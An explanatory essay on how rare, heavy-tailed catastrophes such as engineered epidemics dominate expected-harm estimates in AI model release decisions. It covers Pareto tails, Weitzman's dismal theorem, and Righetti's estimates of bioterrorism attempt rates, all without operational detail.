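# How rare catastrophes dominate expected harm in AI release decisions

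## Expected harm and what a release decision asks of it

Expected harm is the average harm an activity causes per year, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Engineers and insurers use such averages to compare dangers that differ in frequency and size. In AI governance, expected harm matters chiefly for release decisions, in which a developer chooses whether to make a model available, to whom, and with which safeguards. Some people with access to a capable model may want to use it for fraud, breaking into computer networks or, at the extreme, killing large numbers of people, and the developer has to judge in advance how much harm would follow. A few very large and very unlikely outcomes can make up most of the average, in which case the decision depends on the numbers that are hardest to estimate.

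Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, write that the risks of the most capable AI systems could largely stem from a small number of "go/no-go decisions", including whether to release a system. A developer that releases a system accepts some level of risk, whether or not it has estimated that level. Their example is a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon by following a system's instructions. They define risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm, and the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) defines it in almost the same way. Severity is how much harm an event causes if it occurs, usually measured in deaths or money.

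Multiplying likelihood by severity is the simplest way to combine them. With a common unit, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage, a company can compare cyberattacks and biological weapons on the same terms, as Koessler and colleagues point out, and avoid spending heavily on one danger while tolerating a larger one elsewhere. But expected harm alone can't determine whether to release a model, because a company or regulator also considers the model's benefits when deciding how much harm is acceptable.

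In practice, developers rely mostly on tests of what a model can do, with thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Expected harm also informs which tests they choose. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes threat modelling as a search for the most plausible pathways to harm and their expected damages, which a developer can use to decide which capabilities to test for.

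### The formula

For a single kind of attack the calculation has three factors:

> expected annual harm = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × mean harm per success

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compute this product separately for each kind of attack and add up the results. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use the same three terms but split the first into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes per year. *Dark Speculation* (2025) uses a closely related model from insurance, the compound Poisson process, in which harmful events occur at random at some average rate and each causes a loss of random size. The average yearly loss is the average number of events per year multiplied by the mean loss per event.

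Most attacks have several stages, and the attacker has to get through all of them, so the probability of success is the product of the probabilities at each stage. An attacker with a 50% chance at each of five stages, given success at the earlier ones, completes the attack about 3% of the time.

A release decision depends on how much harm the model adds. To find this, an analyst calculates the total expected harm with and without the model and takes the difference. Suppose that fraudsters make 2,000 attempts a year, that 5% succeed, and that each success costs the victim $10,000 on average. The expected annual harm is $1 million. If a model raises the number of attempts to 3,000 and the success rate to 6%, these modest increases multiply, and the harm rises to $1.8 million. The model accounts for $0.8 million of that. Harm that would have happened anyway cancels out, so even a grave danger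 adds nothing to the case against release if the model doesn't change it. The increase in an attacker's chance of success, or in the harm done, is called uplift.

The terms of release enter the equation as a multiplier. Anterola and colleagues set it at 1 for a model that the public can query through a programming interface on the developer's own servers. Restricting access lowers it below 1, and publishing the model's weights, the numerical parameters that anyone can then copy and alter, can raise it above 1. A fuller version of their equation gives each kind of attack its own multiplier. This seems better because an identity check that turns away casual fraudsters may do little to stop a patient and well-funded group. They state that their values are assumptions, and a real audit would have to replace them with measurements.

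### Mean, median and tail

The third factor is a mean, and for some kinds of harm the mean is very different from what usually happens. A distribution describes the possible sizes of a quantity and how often each occurs. Its mean is the total divided by the number of cases, and its median is the middle value, with half the cases on either side. For harms, the tail is the part of the distribution far from the centre that contains the largest ones. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are likely enough that one event can be larger than all the others combined.

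Adult heights have a thin tail. Adding the tallest man on record, at 2.72 metres, to a group of 9,100 adults with an average height of 1.70 metres raises the average by about a tenth of a millimetre. Deaths per terrorist attack have a heavier tail. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) analysed 9,101 deadly attacks since 1968, with a mean of 4.35 deaths. The largest, the attack on New York on 11 September 2001, killed 2,749 people, about 7% of all the deaths. Without it the mean would be about 4.05.

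Clauset and colleagues show how foreign this is to everyday experience by imagining that Americans' heights had roughly the same average as now but followed a power law, the heavy-tailed distribution that fits the larger attacks. Nearly 60,000 people would then be as tall as the tallest man on record, one would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall.

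The median does not show how much harm rare catastrophes do. The New York Times' *How Many Die in a Typical Terror Attack?* (2016) used a database of 140,000 attacks since 1970, and in more than half of them nobody died. The median death toll is therefore zero, and an analyst who calculated expected harm from the median instead of the mean would conclude that terrorism does no harm.

A long record of small attacks does not give a very precise estimate of mean harm. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, worked with 13,274 deadly events and treated the attacks of 11 September as one event, nearly six times as deadly as the next largest. Because large events are so rare, they explain, the data fluctuate most in the upper tail, where estimates most need to be accurate.

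### An example with two harms

Consider an invented model with two kinds of misuse. The common one causes 10,000 harms a year, each of size 1. The rare one has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing 100 million harms of the same size. The common misuse contributes 10,000 to the expected annual harm. The rare one contributes 100 million divided by 1,000, or 100,000. Together they make 110,000, and 91% of it comes from the rare misuse. (The arithmetic takes for granted that harms simply add up, so that 100 million of them are exactly 100 million times as bad as one.)

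The harm in any actual year would be far from this average. In 999 years out of 1,000 the harm is 10,000, and in the remaining year it is a little over 100 million. A decade passes without the rare event 99% of the time, and a century about 90% of the time. After a century, people would have excellent statistics on the common misuse but most likely no observations of the rare misuse that makes up nine-tenths of the expected harm.

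The next table gives the effect of a tenfold error in either estimate.

| Estimate | Common misuse | Rare misuse | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| As stated | 10,000 | 100,000 | 110,000 |
| Common misuse ten times less frequent | 1,000 | 100,000 | 101,000 |
| Common misuse ten times more frequent | 100,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Rare event ten times less likely | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Rare event ten times more likely | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,010,000 |

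A tenfold error in the estimate of common misuse changes total expected harm by at most a factor of two, while a tenfold error in the estimate of the rare event can put the total anywhere from 20,000 to about a million. The rare estimate is also more likely to be that far off. Someone who counts 10,000 incidents a year will not be wrong by a factor of ten, but an estimate of 1 in 1,000 for something that has never happened could easily be.

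The choice of safeguards changes in the same way. A measure that ended the common misuse entirely would prevent 10,000 harms in an average year. A measure that lowered the probability of the rare event by a tenth, from 1 in 1,000 to 0.9 in 1,000, would prevent as many on average, but the developer could not tell from ordinary experience whether it had worked.

### Why mass-casualty misuse is the standard case

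Some kinds of misuse are quite unlike this example. In an illustrative estimate, Anterola and colleagues put the harm from cyberattacks due to public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at about $68 billion a year. About 73% of that comes from phishing, business email fraud and commodity malware, which have very many victims and modest losses per victim. They acknowledge that the 73% depends on how they divided up existing cybercrime, but researchers could at least correct it using existing victim surveys and incident reports.

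Deliberate epidemics are the opposite case. A bomb harms only the people near it, but a contagious disease keeps spreading from person to person with no further effort by whoever released it. The death toll therefore has little to do with the attacker's resources, and one successful attack is enough. BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics* lists seven acute disasters since 1900 that each killed more than 10 million people. Three are epidemics (the influenza of 1918, HIV/AIDS and COVID-19), and the others are the two world wars and two famines in China. The wars took whole states to fight, whereas a handful of people could in principle start an epidemic.

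Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, studies that possibility: an individual or a group of up to five who set out to cause an epidemic. Part of the reason for the choice is that such people are among the least likely to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to make a difference. Righetti's formula has six factors, but they are the same three in finer divisions:

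- The attempts come from the number of people with the relevant education and money, multiplied by the share who would try in a given year.
- The probability of success combines success in the laboratory, success in carrying out the plan undetected, and the chance that a release grows into an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths.
- The harm per success is the number of deaths in such an epidemic, for which Righetti's estimate is 2.5 million, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million.

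That central figure is about 900 times the death toll of the attack on New York. Righetti estimates that if future AI systems gave such people substantial help with both laboratory work and planning, and nobody took countermeasures, the yearly chance of an epidemic from this source would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Even at the higher rate, about 99 years in 100 would pass without such an epidemic. Righetti's 90% range for the higher death figure is very wide, from 1,200 to 305,000.

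Anterola and colleagues conclude that none of the three factors in such an estimate can be observed for biological attacks, because the rate of sophisticated attempts is effectively zero, nobody has seen an attacker complete the whole sequence, and the death toll is hypothetical. Analysts therefore draw on expert judgement, other kinds of attack and natural epidemics. Expert judgement leaves the size of the harm very uncertain. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, respondents spread their probabilities over five levels of severity. The highest level covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. For 18 of 24 risks, respondents gave that level at least a 10% chance within five years, but they also placed substantial probability on the middle levels. This suggests that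 they were less sure how large the harm would be than whether it would occur.

Koessler and colleagues consider risk estimates the ideal basis for a release decision in theory, but too unreliable at present to determine one. They would use the estimates only to inform the decision. This leaves open what should determine it when most of the expected harm comes from an event that nobody has observed.

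## How a heavy tail takes over the average

In the two-harm example, the rare misuse had a single size, but real catastrophes vary in size. Their share of expected harm depends on how quickly their probability falls as their size increases.

### The Pareto distribution

The simplest heavy-tailed model is the Pareto distribution, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who used it to describe wealth. If m is the smallest possible size, the chance that an event exceeds a size x is

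> P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

The tail exponent α sets how fast the chance falls. At α = 2, events ten times as large are a hundred times as rare. At α = 1 they are ten times as rare, and at α = 0.5 only about three times. The same ratio holds at every scale, from 10 deaths to 100 and from 1 million to 10 million. (Many works give the exponent of the probability density instead, which is larger by one. All exponents here are tail exponents.)

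The mean of a quantity that can't be negative equals the area under the curve of P(X > x). Below m the chance is 1, which contributes an area of m. Above m the area is m/(α − 1), provided that α is greater than 1. Together they give

> mean = αm/(α − 1)

With m = 1, the mean is 1.5 at α = 3, 2 at α = 2 and 11 at α = 1.1. When α is close to 1, a small error in α changes the mean a lot. For example, the mean is 7.7 at α = 1.15 and 21 at α = 1.05.

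The tail share follows from the mean. Events above some size t again have a Pareto distribution, with the same α but with t as the smallest size, so their own mean is αt/(α − 1). Multiplying this by the chance of exceeding t, and dividing by the mean of all events, gives

> share of total harm from events above t = (t/m)^(1 − α)

At α = 1.1, only one event in 2,000 is more than a thousand times the smallest size, but these events account for half of all the harm. At α = 2, events that large account for 0.1% of the harm.

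To find the share of the largest fraction q of events, an analyst sets (m/t)^α equal to q, solves for t and puts the result into the formula above:

> share of total harm from the largest fraction q = q^(1 − 1/α)

| α | Median (m = 1) | Mean (m = 1) | Share of the largest 1% | Share of the largest 0.01% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 3 | 21.5% | 4.6% |
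| 1.1 | 1.9 | 11 | 66% | 43% |

From the top of the table to the bottom, the median hardly changes, while the largest 1%'s share of the total rises from a twentieth to two-thirds. Under the 80/20 rule, the richest 20% of people own 80% of the wealth. *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) gives a density exponent of about 2.16 for exactly this split, which makes α about 1.16. Wealth in the United States is slightly more concentrated. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* puts its α at about 1.1, which means the richest 20% own about 86% of it.

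### Why a quiet record is misleading

In a record of 100 events, the largest is typically about the size that one event in 100 exceeds. The column for the largest 1% therefore also approximates the share of the true mean that comes from sizes larger than any in the record. This share is less than 5% at α = 3, small enough for an analyst to ignore, but two-thirds at α = 1.1. In that case the true mean is 11, and sizes up to the one-in-100 level contribute only 3.8 of it.

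An analyst who averages such a record will usually underestimate the mean. Occasionally a record contains a giant event, and its average is far too high. These errors cancel out over many records, but the analyst has only one, and it most likely contains no giant event. More data help only slowly. At α = 1.1, with 10,000 events, 43% of the mean still comes from events larger than the typical largest one in the record, and reducing that share to 10% would take about 100 billion events.

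### Infinite means and ceilings

At α = 1 or below, the area under the curve is infinite, and so is the mean. Any actual set of events still has a finite average, but *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* explains that this average varies enormously from one set to the next, so the average of one set does not predict the average of another. The paper estimates an α in this range, about 0.8, for the severity of 119 wars between 1816 and 1980, measured as battle deaths relative to population.

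Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, point out that many harms have a ceiling. A firm can't lose more than it is worth, and a war can't kill more than the world's population. The ceiling makes the mean finite, so an expected death toll can't be infinite. But observed events lie so far below the ceiling that distributions with and without one look practically the same in the data. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) applies the same reasoning to pandemics. An analyst therefore has to choose the ceiling on other grounds, and for small α this choice determines the estimated mean.

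In the next table the smallest size is 1, and any draw above the ceiling counts as the ceiling.

| α | Median | Mean, ceiling 50 million | Mean, ceiling 5 billion | Mean, no ceiling |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 1.1 | 1.9 | 9.3 | 9.9 | 11 |
| 1 | 2 | 19 | 23 | infinite |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 169 | 431 | infinite |
| 0.5 | 4 | 14,000 | 141,000 | infinite |

At α = 1.5, the ceiling makes no visible difference to the mean. At α = 0.5, raising the ceiling a hundredfold makes the mean ten times larger, while the median stays at 4. Half of the mean of 141,000 comes from events that reach the ceiling. These occur about once in 71,000 events, so no realistic record of attacks would contain one.

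An analyst can also impose a ceiling in different ways. The table counts every draw above the ceiling as equal to the ceiling. An analyst could instead rule out larger draws and scale up the probabilities of the rest, which at α = 0.5 and a ceiling of 5 billion lowers the mean to about 71,000. Taleb and Cirillo prefer a smooth transformation that bends the tail gradually as it approaches the ceiling, and their formula gives about 125,000. Corral (2020), in *Finite-size scaling versus dual random variables and shadow moments*, objects that there are infinitely many such ad hoc options, each producing a different mean. The objection is sound, but in this example the means from the three methods differ by at most a factor of two, while raising α from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the mean by a factor of more than 300.

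### One big event

A total can be unusually large because many events are each somewhat larger than usual, or because one is enormous. The first is more likely when the distribution has thin tails. For example, if the heights of two adults add up to 3.9 metres, both are most likely about 1.95 metres tall. With heavy tails, a very large total almost always comes from a single event, which probability theorists call the principle of a single big jump.

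Suppose that ten events occur, each with α = 1.5 and a smallest size of 1, so that their total is 30 on average. The chance that at least one of them exceeds 1,000 is about 1 in 3,200. The chance that two of them exceed even 300 is about 1 in 600,000. If the total comes to more than 1,000, then, it is nearly certain that one event supplied most of it. For very large totals the general rule is

> P(total of n events > t) ≈ n × (m/t)^α

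which is just the chance that at least one of the n events exceeds t by itself.

The principle also applies when the number of events is random, as in the compound Poisson process that *Dark Speculation* borrows from insurance. (That model assumes a finite mean loss, so it excludes a tail exponent of 1 or below unless losses have a ceiling.) Most of the loss in a terrible year then usually comes from one event. Estimating how likely such a year is requires the rate of events and the tail of the loss distribution, and better data on the typical event would add little.

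The typical size of the largest of n events grows as n^(1/α). Quadrupling the number of events makes the largest about twice as large at α = 2 and about sixteen times as large at α = 0.5. An AI model that increased the number of attacks without making any of them more deadly would therefore still raise the typical size of the worst attack over a given period.

### The lognormal alternative

Some skewed distributions are lognormal rather than power laws, meaning that the logarithm of the size follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. A lognormal distribution tends to arise when many independent factors multiply. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* says the abundance of North American bird species, which ranges over more than five orders of magnitude, is probably lognormal. In a lognormal distribution, the chance of exceeding a size eventually falls faster than any inverse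 power of that size, so the mean is always finite.

Pareto and lognormal distributions are hard to tell apart. On a graph with logarithmic scales, a Pareto distribution's exceedance curve is a straight line, while a lognormal's bends downward, but a wide lognormal bends so gently that part of its curve can look straight. The table compares a Pareto distribution with α = 1 and a minimum size of 1 to a lognormal that matches it at two points.

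| Size exceeded by | Pareto | Lognormal |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 event in 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 event in 100 | 100 | 143 |
| 1 event in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 event in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 69,000 |
| Mean | infinite | 9.8 |

An analyst with a few hundred large events would struggle to tell which curve is right. The curves only differ clearly at sizes beyond those in the record, where they are a factor of 14 apart in size. In principle, one also has a finite mean and the other an infinite mean.

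Even though this lognormal has a finite mean, rare events still dominate it, with the largest 1% of events accounting for 59% of the total. With a ceiling of 5 billion, the Pareto mean is 23, which is within a factor of about two and a half of the lognormal mean. At least when α is near 1, the choice of curve affects the probability of the very worst events more than it affects the mean. At smaller exponents, both means can be huge.

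### Uncertainty about the tail makes it heavier

In practice, analysts have to estimate α, and their uncertainty about it makes the tail heavier. Suppose an analyst considers α = 1.2 and α = 2 equally likely, with a smallest size of 1. The means for these two values are 6 and 2, so the expected size is 4. Using the midpoint, α = 1.6, would give a mean of only 2.7. It would also understate the chance of exceeding 1,000 by a factor of 8, and the chance of exceeding 1 million by a factor of about 126. Almost all the probability of exceeding 1 million comes from the case in which α is 1.2. Far out, the tail of the analyst's overall distribution is approximately that of the candidate with the lowest α, multiplied by the probability that this candidate is right.

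A small doubt about the exponent α is enough to produce this effect. If an analyst assigns 90% probability to α = 1.5 and 10% to α = 0.5 with a ceiling of 5 billion, the mean is about 14,000, of which the likelier hypothesis contributes 2.7. Without a ceiling, any nonzero probability that α is 1 or below would make the mean infinite.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman built a general argument on this effect in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), and called its conclusion the "dismal theorem". His model has two periods, the present and a future roughly two centuries away. Consumption, meaning the material standard of living after subtracting climate damage, is 1 today and an uncertain amount C in the future.

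Weitzman's argument starts from marginal utility, the value of one extra unit of consumption, which is higher the poorer people are. He uses the standard formula C^(−η), where C is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. At η = 2, halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable, and as C approaches zero the value grows without limit. In the theorem, the amount people today should give up to provide one guaranteed extra unit in the future is proportional to the expected value of C^(−η).

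Let Y be the logarithm of C, so that C^(−η) equals e^(−ηY), and suppose Y is normally distributed with a known standard deviation. Very low values of Y are then so improbable that the expectation of e^(−ηY) is finite. Weitzman notes that thousands of applications in economics rely on formulas of this kind.

But nobody knows the standard deviation. Researchers have to infer it from a limited number of observations, n, and from prior knowledge, whose strength Weitzman represents by a number k. They then have to average over all the standard deviations the evidence allows, which turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution. The two distributions look almost the same in the middle, but the tails of the Student-t follow a power law.

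In a collapse of size y, consumption falls to e^(−y). Far out in the tail, the probability of such a collapse shrinks roughly as y^(−(n + k)), while the value of an extra unit of consumption grows as e^(ηy). Exponential growth eventually outpaces any power-law decline, so the expected value of that unit is infinite for any finite number of observations.

To avoid an infinite answer, Weitzman sets a lowest possible level of consumption. This floor depends on a parameter λ, which resembles the value that economists put on a statistical life but applies to the survival of civilisation. With η = 2, a λ of 100 puts the floor at about 1% of present consumption and a λ of 1,000 at about 0.1%. Weitzman proves that the expected value grows without limit as λ does. It is finite for any particular λ, but it may depend heavily on λ, which nobody knows how to set. Weitzman considers this dependence the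 real problem, which remains even when an arbitrary bound removes the infinity.

For example, if η = 2 and n + k = 10, the product of probability and value, ignoring constant factors, falls until y = 5, where consumption is 0.7% of today's, and then rises. It reaches 23,000 by y = 20, where consumption is two billionths of today's. A floor on consumption at 1% of today's level would cut off the sum before the rise begins, so with this much knowledge the extreme tail would hardly matter. Weitzman accepts that conventional analysis works when n + k is large enough relative to λ, but doubts that this is so for climate change.

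### Nordhaus's reply

Since 2009, the economist William Nordhaus had disputed how widely the theorem applies. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), he describes it as holding under limited conditions on uncertainty and preferences. A 2010 draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, sets out these conditions.

One condition for Weitzman's result is that marginal utility rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus considers this unrealistic and gives the example of an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. Weitzman's utility function implies that society should pay even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Real societies tolerate tiny risks of ruin when preventing them is too expensive. Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues have since worked out which utility functions make a cost-benefit analysis less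 sensitive to the assumed distribution.

The tail must also be heavy enough relative to the aversion to risk. In Nordhaus's simplified model, the probability density of very low consumption is proportional to c^k. (This k is not Weitzman's.) Expected marginal utility is then finite whenever η is less than k + 1, even if the tail is heavy. To estimate the tail exponent, Nordhaus examined falls in output per head over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The exponent was about 4.2 for all the disasters and 2.4, with a wide margin of error, for falls of more than 70%. Taking an exponent of 3, Nordhaus concludes that the theorem would need an η of at least 4, more than economists normally observe. This threshold seems slightly too high, because Nordhaus estimated the exponent from the cumulative curve, for which the threshold equals the exponent, 3. At the exponent for the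 very worst disasters, the threshold is 2.4, not far above the η of 2 that Weitzman considers plausible.

Weitzman's result also depends on what researchers know in advance. It requires an uncertain quantity with no upper limit, which people learn about from a sample. Nordhaus replies that climate scientists also rely on physics and ancient ice, and he uses an Antarctic ice core to argue that a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by no more than about 12 °C. A firm limit of that kind removes the infinity. Weitzman had anticipated this reply and argued that even if warming has a limit, the damage from extreme warming is so uncertain as to be practically unbounded.

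The most relevant objection for a release decision is that the theorem does not model the effects of policies. Suppose asteroids could cause unlimited harm but none of the available measures would stop the worst of them. The expected harm would be infinite with or without these measures, so the worst asteroids would be irrelevant to the choice. The choice depends on how much an action changes the tail, just as a developer has to look at uplift instead of the total danger.

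By 2011 the two disagreed less than the mathematics suggests. Weitzman (2011) said he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the particular formalism, and Nordhaus accepted in a draft of his article for the same symposium that tail events are sometimes extremely important. On the question of bounds, Phillips-Robins (2022) takes a position between theirs in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, arguing that extinction limits how bad things can get, so the expected loss can't be infinite, but that the result still depends heavily on where the analyst puts the limit.

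The theorem as it stands does not hold for expected deaths. Its infinite result comes from a value that grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, whereas a death toll counts each death once and cannot exceed the world's population. Unknown parameters still make the tail heavier, however, and the expected death toll still depends on a ceiling.

### What drops out of the comparison

Nordhaus's draft offers a test for how much a tail matters. Suppose engineers write a building code for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then repeat the analysis for the worst in 1,000 years, in 10,000 years, and so on. If the recommended distance from the fault stays the same, the tail is irrelevant. If the distance grows but eventually settles, Nordhaus calls this weak tail dominance. If it never settles, the dominance is strong and there is no best policy. A ceiling on severity rules out strong dominance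 for expected deaths, but the estimate may settle only once the analysis includes events near the ceiling.

With α = 0.5 and a ceiling of 5 billion, 999 of every 1,000 events are smaller than 1 million. Together they contribute about 1,000 to a mean of 141,000, or 0.7%. Preventing all of them would reduce expected harm by less than preventing one in a hundred of the events above 1 million. The smaller events are still just as harmful, and almost every event people experienced would be one of them. But a developer who ranked safeguards by expected harm alone could ignore the smaller events and nearly always reach the same ranking. At α = 3, the developer could instead ignore the largest events.

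Some comparisons are still possible when the mean is very uncertain. If a model doubles the number of attacks and leaves the distribution of their severity unchanged, expected harm doubles, whatever α and the ceiling are. A developer who knows nothing about the tail can therefore still rank two safeguards that only reduce the number of attacks. If one of the safeguards acts mainly on the largest attacks, the ranking depends on the tail. The release decision also depends on the tail, because the developer has to weigh the added harm against the model's benefits. That requires an absolute figure for expected harm, which in the example is 14,000 or 141,000 per event depending on the ceiling.

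## Estimating how many people would attempt mass harm

To convert harm per event into harm per year, an analyst needs the number of events per year, which depends on how many people attempt mass harm. The attempt rate is the number of people per million who would start such an attempt each year.

The number of people who would attempt mass harm is the hardest factor in the calculation to observe. Researchers can measure how many volunteers complete a laboratory task with and without a model, and they have death tolls from natural epidemics. But nobody can run an experiment on people who intend to kill thousands, and such people hide their intentions. Righetti, who models epidemics started by individuals and very small groups, expects this uncertainty to be harder to reduce than the others, although governments with secret intelligence may do better.

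### What counts as an attempt

Righetti counts only people who put at least a month of serious effort into creating an epidemic weapon. This excludes people who have attempted nothing, such as someone who tells a pollster that a pandemic would be good for the planet, or someone who would start one if it took only the press of a button.

This threshold matters because most people give up. Righetti estimates that 32% of those who last one month last three months, 16% last six months and 8% last a year. These estimates draw on terrorist case histories and a survey, with data on diets and gym membership as a rough check. At these percentages, a rate of 0.03 per million for attempts of at least a month means about 0.0024 per million for attempts of at least a year. Multiplying the one-month rate by the success rate of people who work for a year would overstate the number of successes about twelvefold.

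### Past attempts and other violence

Because so few people have attempted mass harm, Righetti estimates the rate from reference classes, which are sets of past events that are similar enough to be informative. He states these rates per person-year. Observing 20 million people for 30 years, for example, gives 600 million person-years.

The closest reference class is past attempts to obtain unconventional weapons. One database lists 13 cases between 1993 and 2024 in which someone pursued a biological agent other than a toxin. At least half of those whose education is known had a degree. Righetti therefore counts six or seven cases among about 21 million science and engineering graduates over 30 years, or 0.01 per million per year. This rate could be too high because many of these people may not have wanted an epidemic, or too low because the database misses plots. Righetti assumes that these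 errors roughly cancel.

Rose Hadshar, who compiled a second set of cases for Righetti, asked which groups since 1970 might have chosen an epidemic agent if they had been able to do the biology. She found one strong case and six possible ones. The strong case was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Allowing for the doubtful cases, she estimated a total of about 2.5 cases, or 0.002 per million per year.

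Righetti's main text summarises this evidence as two events in 200 million person-years, or 0.01 per million person-years. But it also describes them as two events in 30 years. Over that period, 20 million graduates make 600 million person-years, which gives a rate of 0.003. The database count still supports 0.01, so past attempts suggest a rate between 0.002 and 0.01.

Other kinds of violence have left better records:

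| Event | Rate per million people per year |
|---|---:|
| Murder-suicides by airline pilots (per million pilots) | 0.3 |
| Serial killers in the United States, 1980s | 0.3 |
| Serial killers in the United States, early 2010s | 0.05 |
| Mass shootings in the United States | 0.08 |
| Public mass shootings in the United States | 0.015 |
| Plots to assassinate a US president | 0.0025 |

Righetti thinks epidemic terrorism is more than ten times rarer than pilot suicides, serial killings and mass shootings, so he uses their rates only as upper limits. He considers assassination plots the closest comparison, partly because records of attempted bioterrorism are so incomplete.

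The main text, however, gives the assassination rate as 32 plots in 400 million person-years, which it rounds to 0.1 per million. This appears to be a mistake. The appendix divides the same 32 plots by an average of 175 million American adults over the years since the Second World War, or almost 14 billion person-years. That gives one plot per 400 million person-years, as in the table. The corrected rate is about forty times lower than 0.1 per million and agrees well with the evidence from past attempts.

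### Beliefs and surveys

Another approach is to count the people whose beliefs might lead them to want an epidemic, and multiply by the share who act on such beliefs. Righetti looks at apocalyptic religion, hatred of humanity and radical environmentalism. He estimates that between 0.05% and 0.5% of working-age Americans hold such beliefs in some form, based on comparing online communities with mainstream movements of known size. He assumes that 2% to 8% of those people support an extreme version.

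To estimate how many would act, he turns to movements with better data. He infers from opinion polls that about 185,000 Americans consider suicide bombing in defence of Islam justified. The country had about 1.6 jihadist attacks a year, or one for every 115,000 people who hold this view. For far-right killings, he finds one per 650,000 supporters of political murder. Broader measures, such as joining a foreign terrorist organisation, give rates as high as one in 6,000. He assumes that 10% to 50% of the attempts would involve an epidemic.

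The median result is 0.1 attempts a year in the United States, or 0.0005 per million people, with a 90% range from about 0.00003 to 0.008 per million. Expected harm depends on the mean, which is more than four times higher, at 0.46 attempts a year or 0.002 per million. Righetti regards this approach as a lower bound because it covers only three ideologies, and some attackers have no developed ideology.

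Righetti and the Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests. Respondents estimated what share of various groups would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to create an epidemic weapon. For science and engineering graduates, the answers ranged from about 0.01 to 100 per million. The appendix gives central values of 0.1 per million for non-experts and 10 per million for experts. The world has about 150,000 laboratory biologists with doctorates, so 10 per million would mean 1.5 attempts a year from that group alone. Two answers implied one person in 1,000, or 150 of these biologists a year. Righetti suspects that some respondents misunderstood the question and treats the survey as an upper bound.

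### The final rates

Righetti gives the reference classes more weight than the survey. He assigns the highest rate to biologists, who are more aware of the possibility and more likely to succeed. Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters, was an anthrax researcher. The last column of the table shows each rate multiplied by the size of the group.

| Group | People worldwide | Attempts per million per year (90% interval) | Attempts per year |
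|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Laboratory biologists with doctorates | 150,000 | 0.3 (0.03–3) | 0.045 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) | 0.6 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.01 (0.003–0.3) | 2 |

If the rates apply to everyone in each group, about 2.6 people a year start an attempt and keep at it for at least a month. Almost all of them lack the skill to succeed. Righetti estimates the chance of an attack by someone with the necessary skill at about 1% a year.

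These rates look high given the evidence behind them. The rate for graduates is twice that of public mass shootings, although Righetti considers epidemic terrorism more than ten times rarer than mass shootings. The discrepancy may arise partly because the shooting statistics count completed attacks, while the attempt rate includes people who give up after a month. The appendix estimates an overall rate of 0.001 attempts per million people per year, with an interval from 0.0002 to 0.02. This is thirty times lower than the main text's rate for graduates, though the intervals overlap.

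Expected harm should also be calculated from means rather than central values. If the uncertainty about the graduates' rate is lognormal, with a median of 0.03 and an interval from 0.003 to 0.3, the mean rate is 0.08. The expected number of attempts by graduates is then 1.6 a year, rather than the 0.6 calculated from the median.

### What two events, or none, can establish

Even a perfect record of two events would leave the underlying rate very uncertain. If attempts occur independently and at a constant rate, the number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is λ, the chance of exactly k attempts is

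> P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

A 95% interval for λ contains the values for which the observed number of events would not be surprisingly high or low. After two events, it runs from 0.24 to 7.2, so the upper end is about thirty times the lower end. If λ were 0.24, the chance of two or more events would be 2.5%, and if λ were 7.2, the chance of two or fewer would also be 2.5%.

Dividing by 600 million person-years gives a rate of between 0.0004 and 0.012 attempts per million person-years. Righetti's central rate for graduates, 0.03, is above this range. At that rate, graduates would have made 18 attempts in 30 years, and the record would be missing about eight of every nine.

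When the record contains no events, the chance of that result is e^(−λ), which falls to 5% at λ = 3. The upper limit on the rate after n person-years without an event is therefore

> upper limit (95%) ≈ 3/n

If none of the 150,000 biologists had made an attempt in 30 years, or 4.5 million person-years, the upper limit on their annual rate would be 0.67 per million, more than twice the rate Righetti assigns them. Establishing that their rate is below 0.01 per million would require 300 million person-years without an attempt, which would take a group this size 2,000 years.

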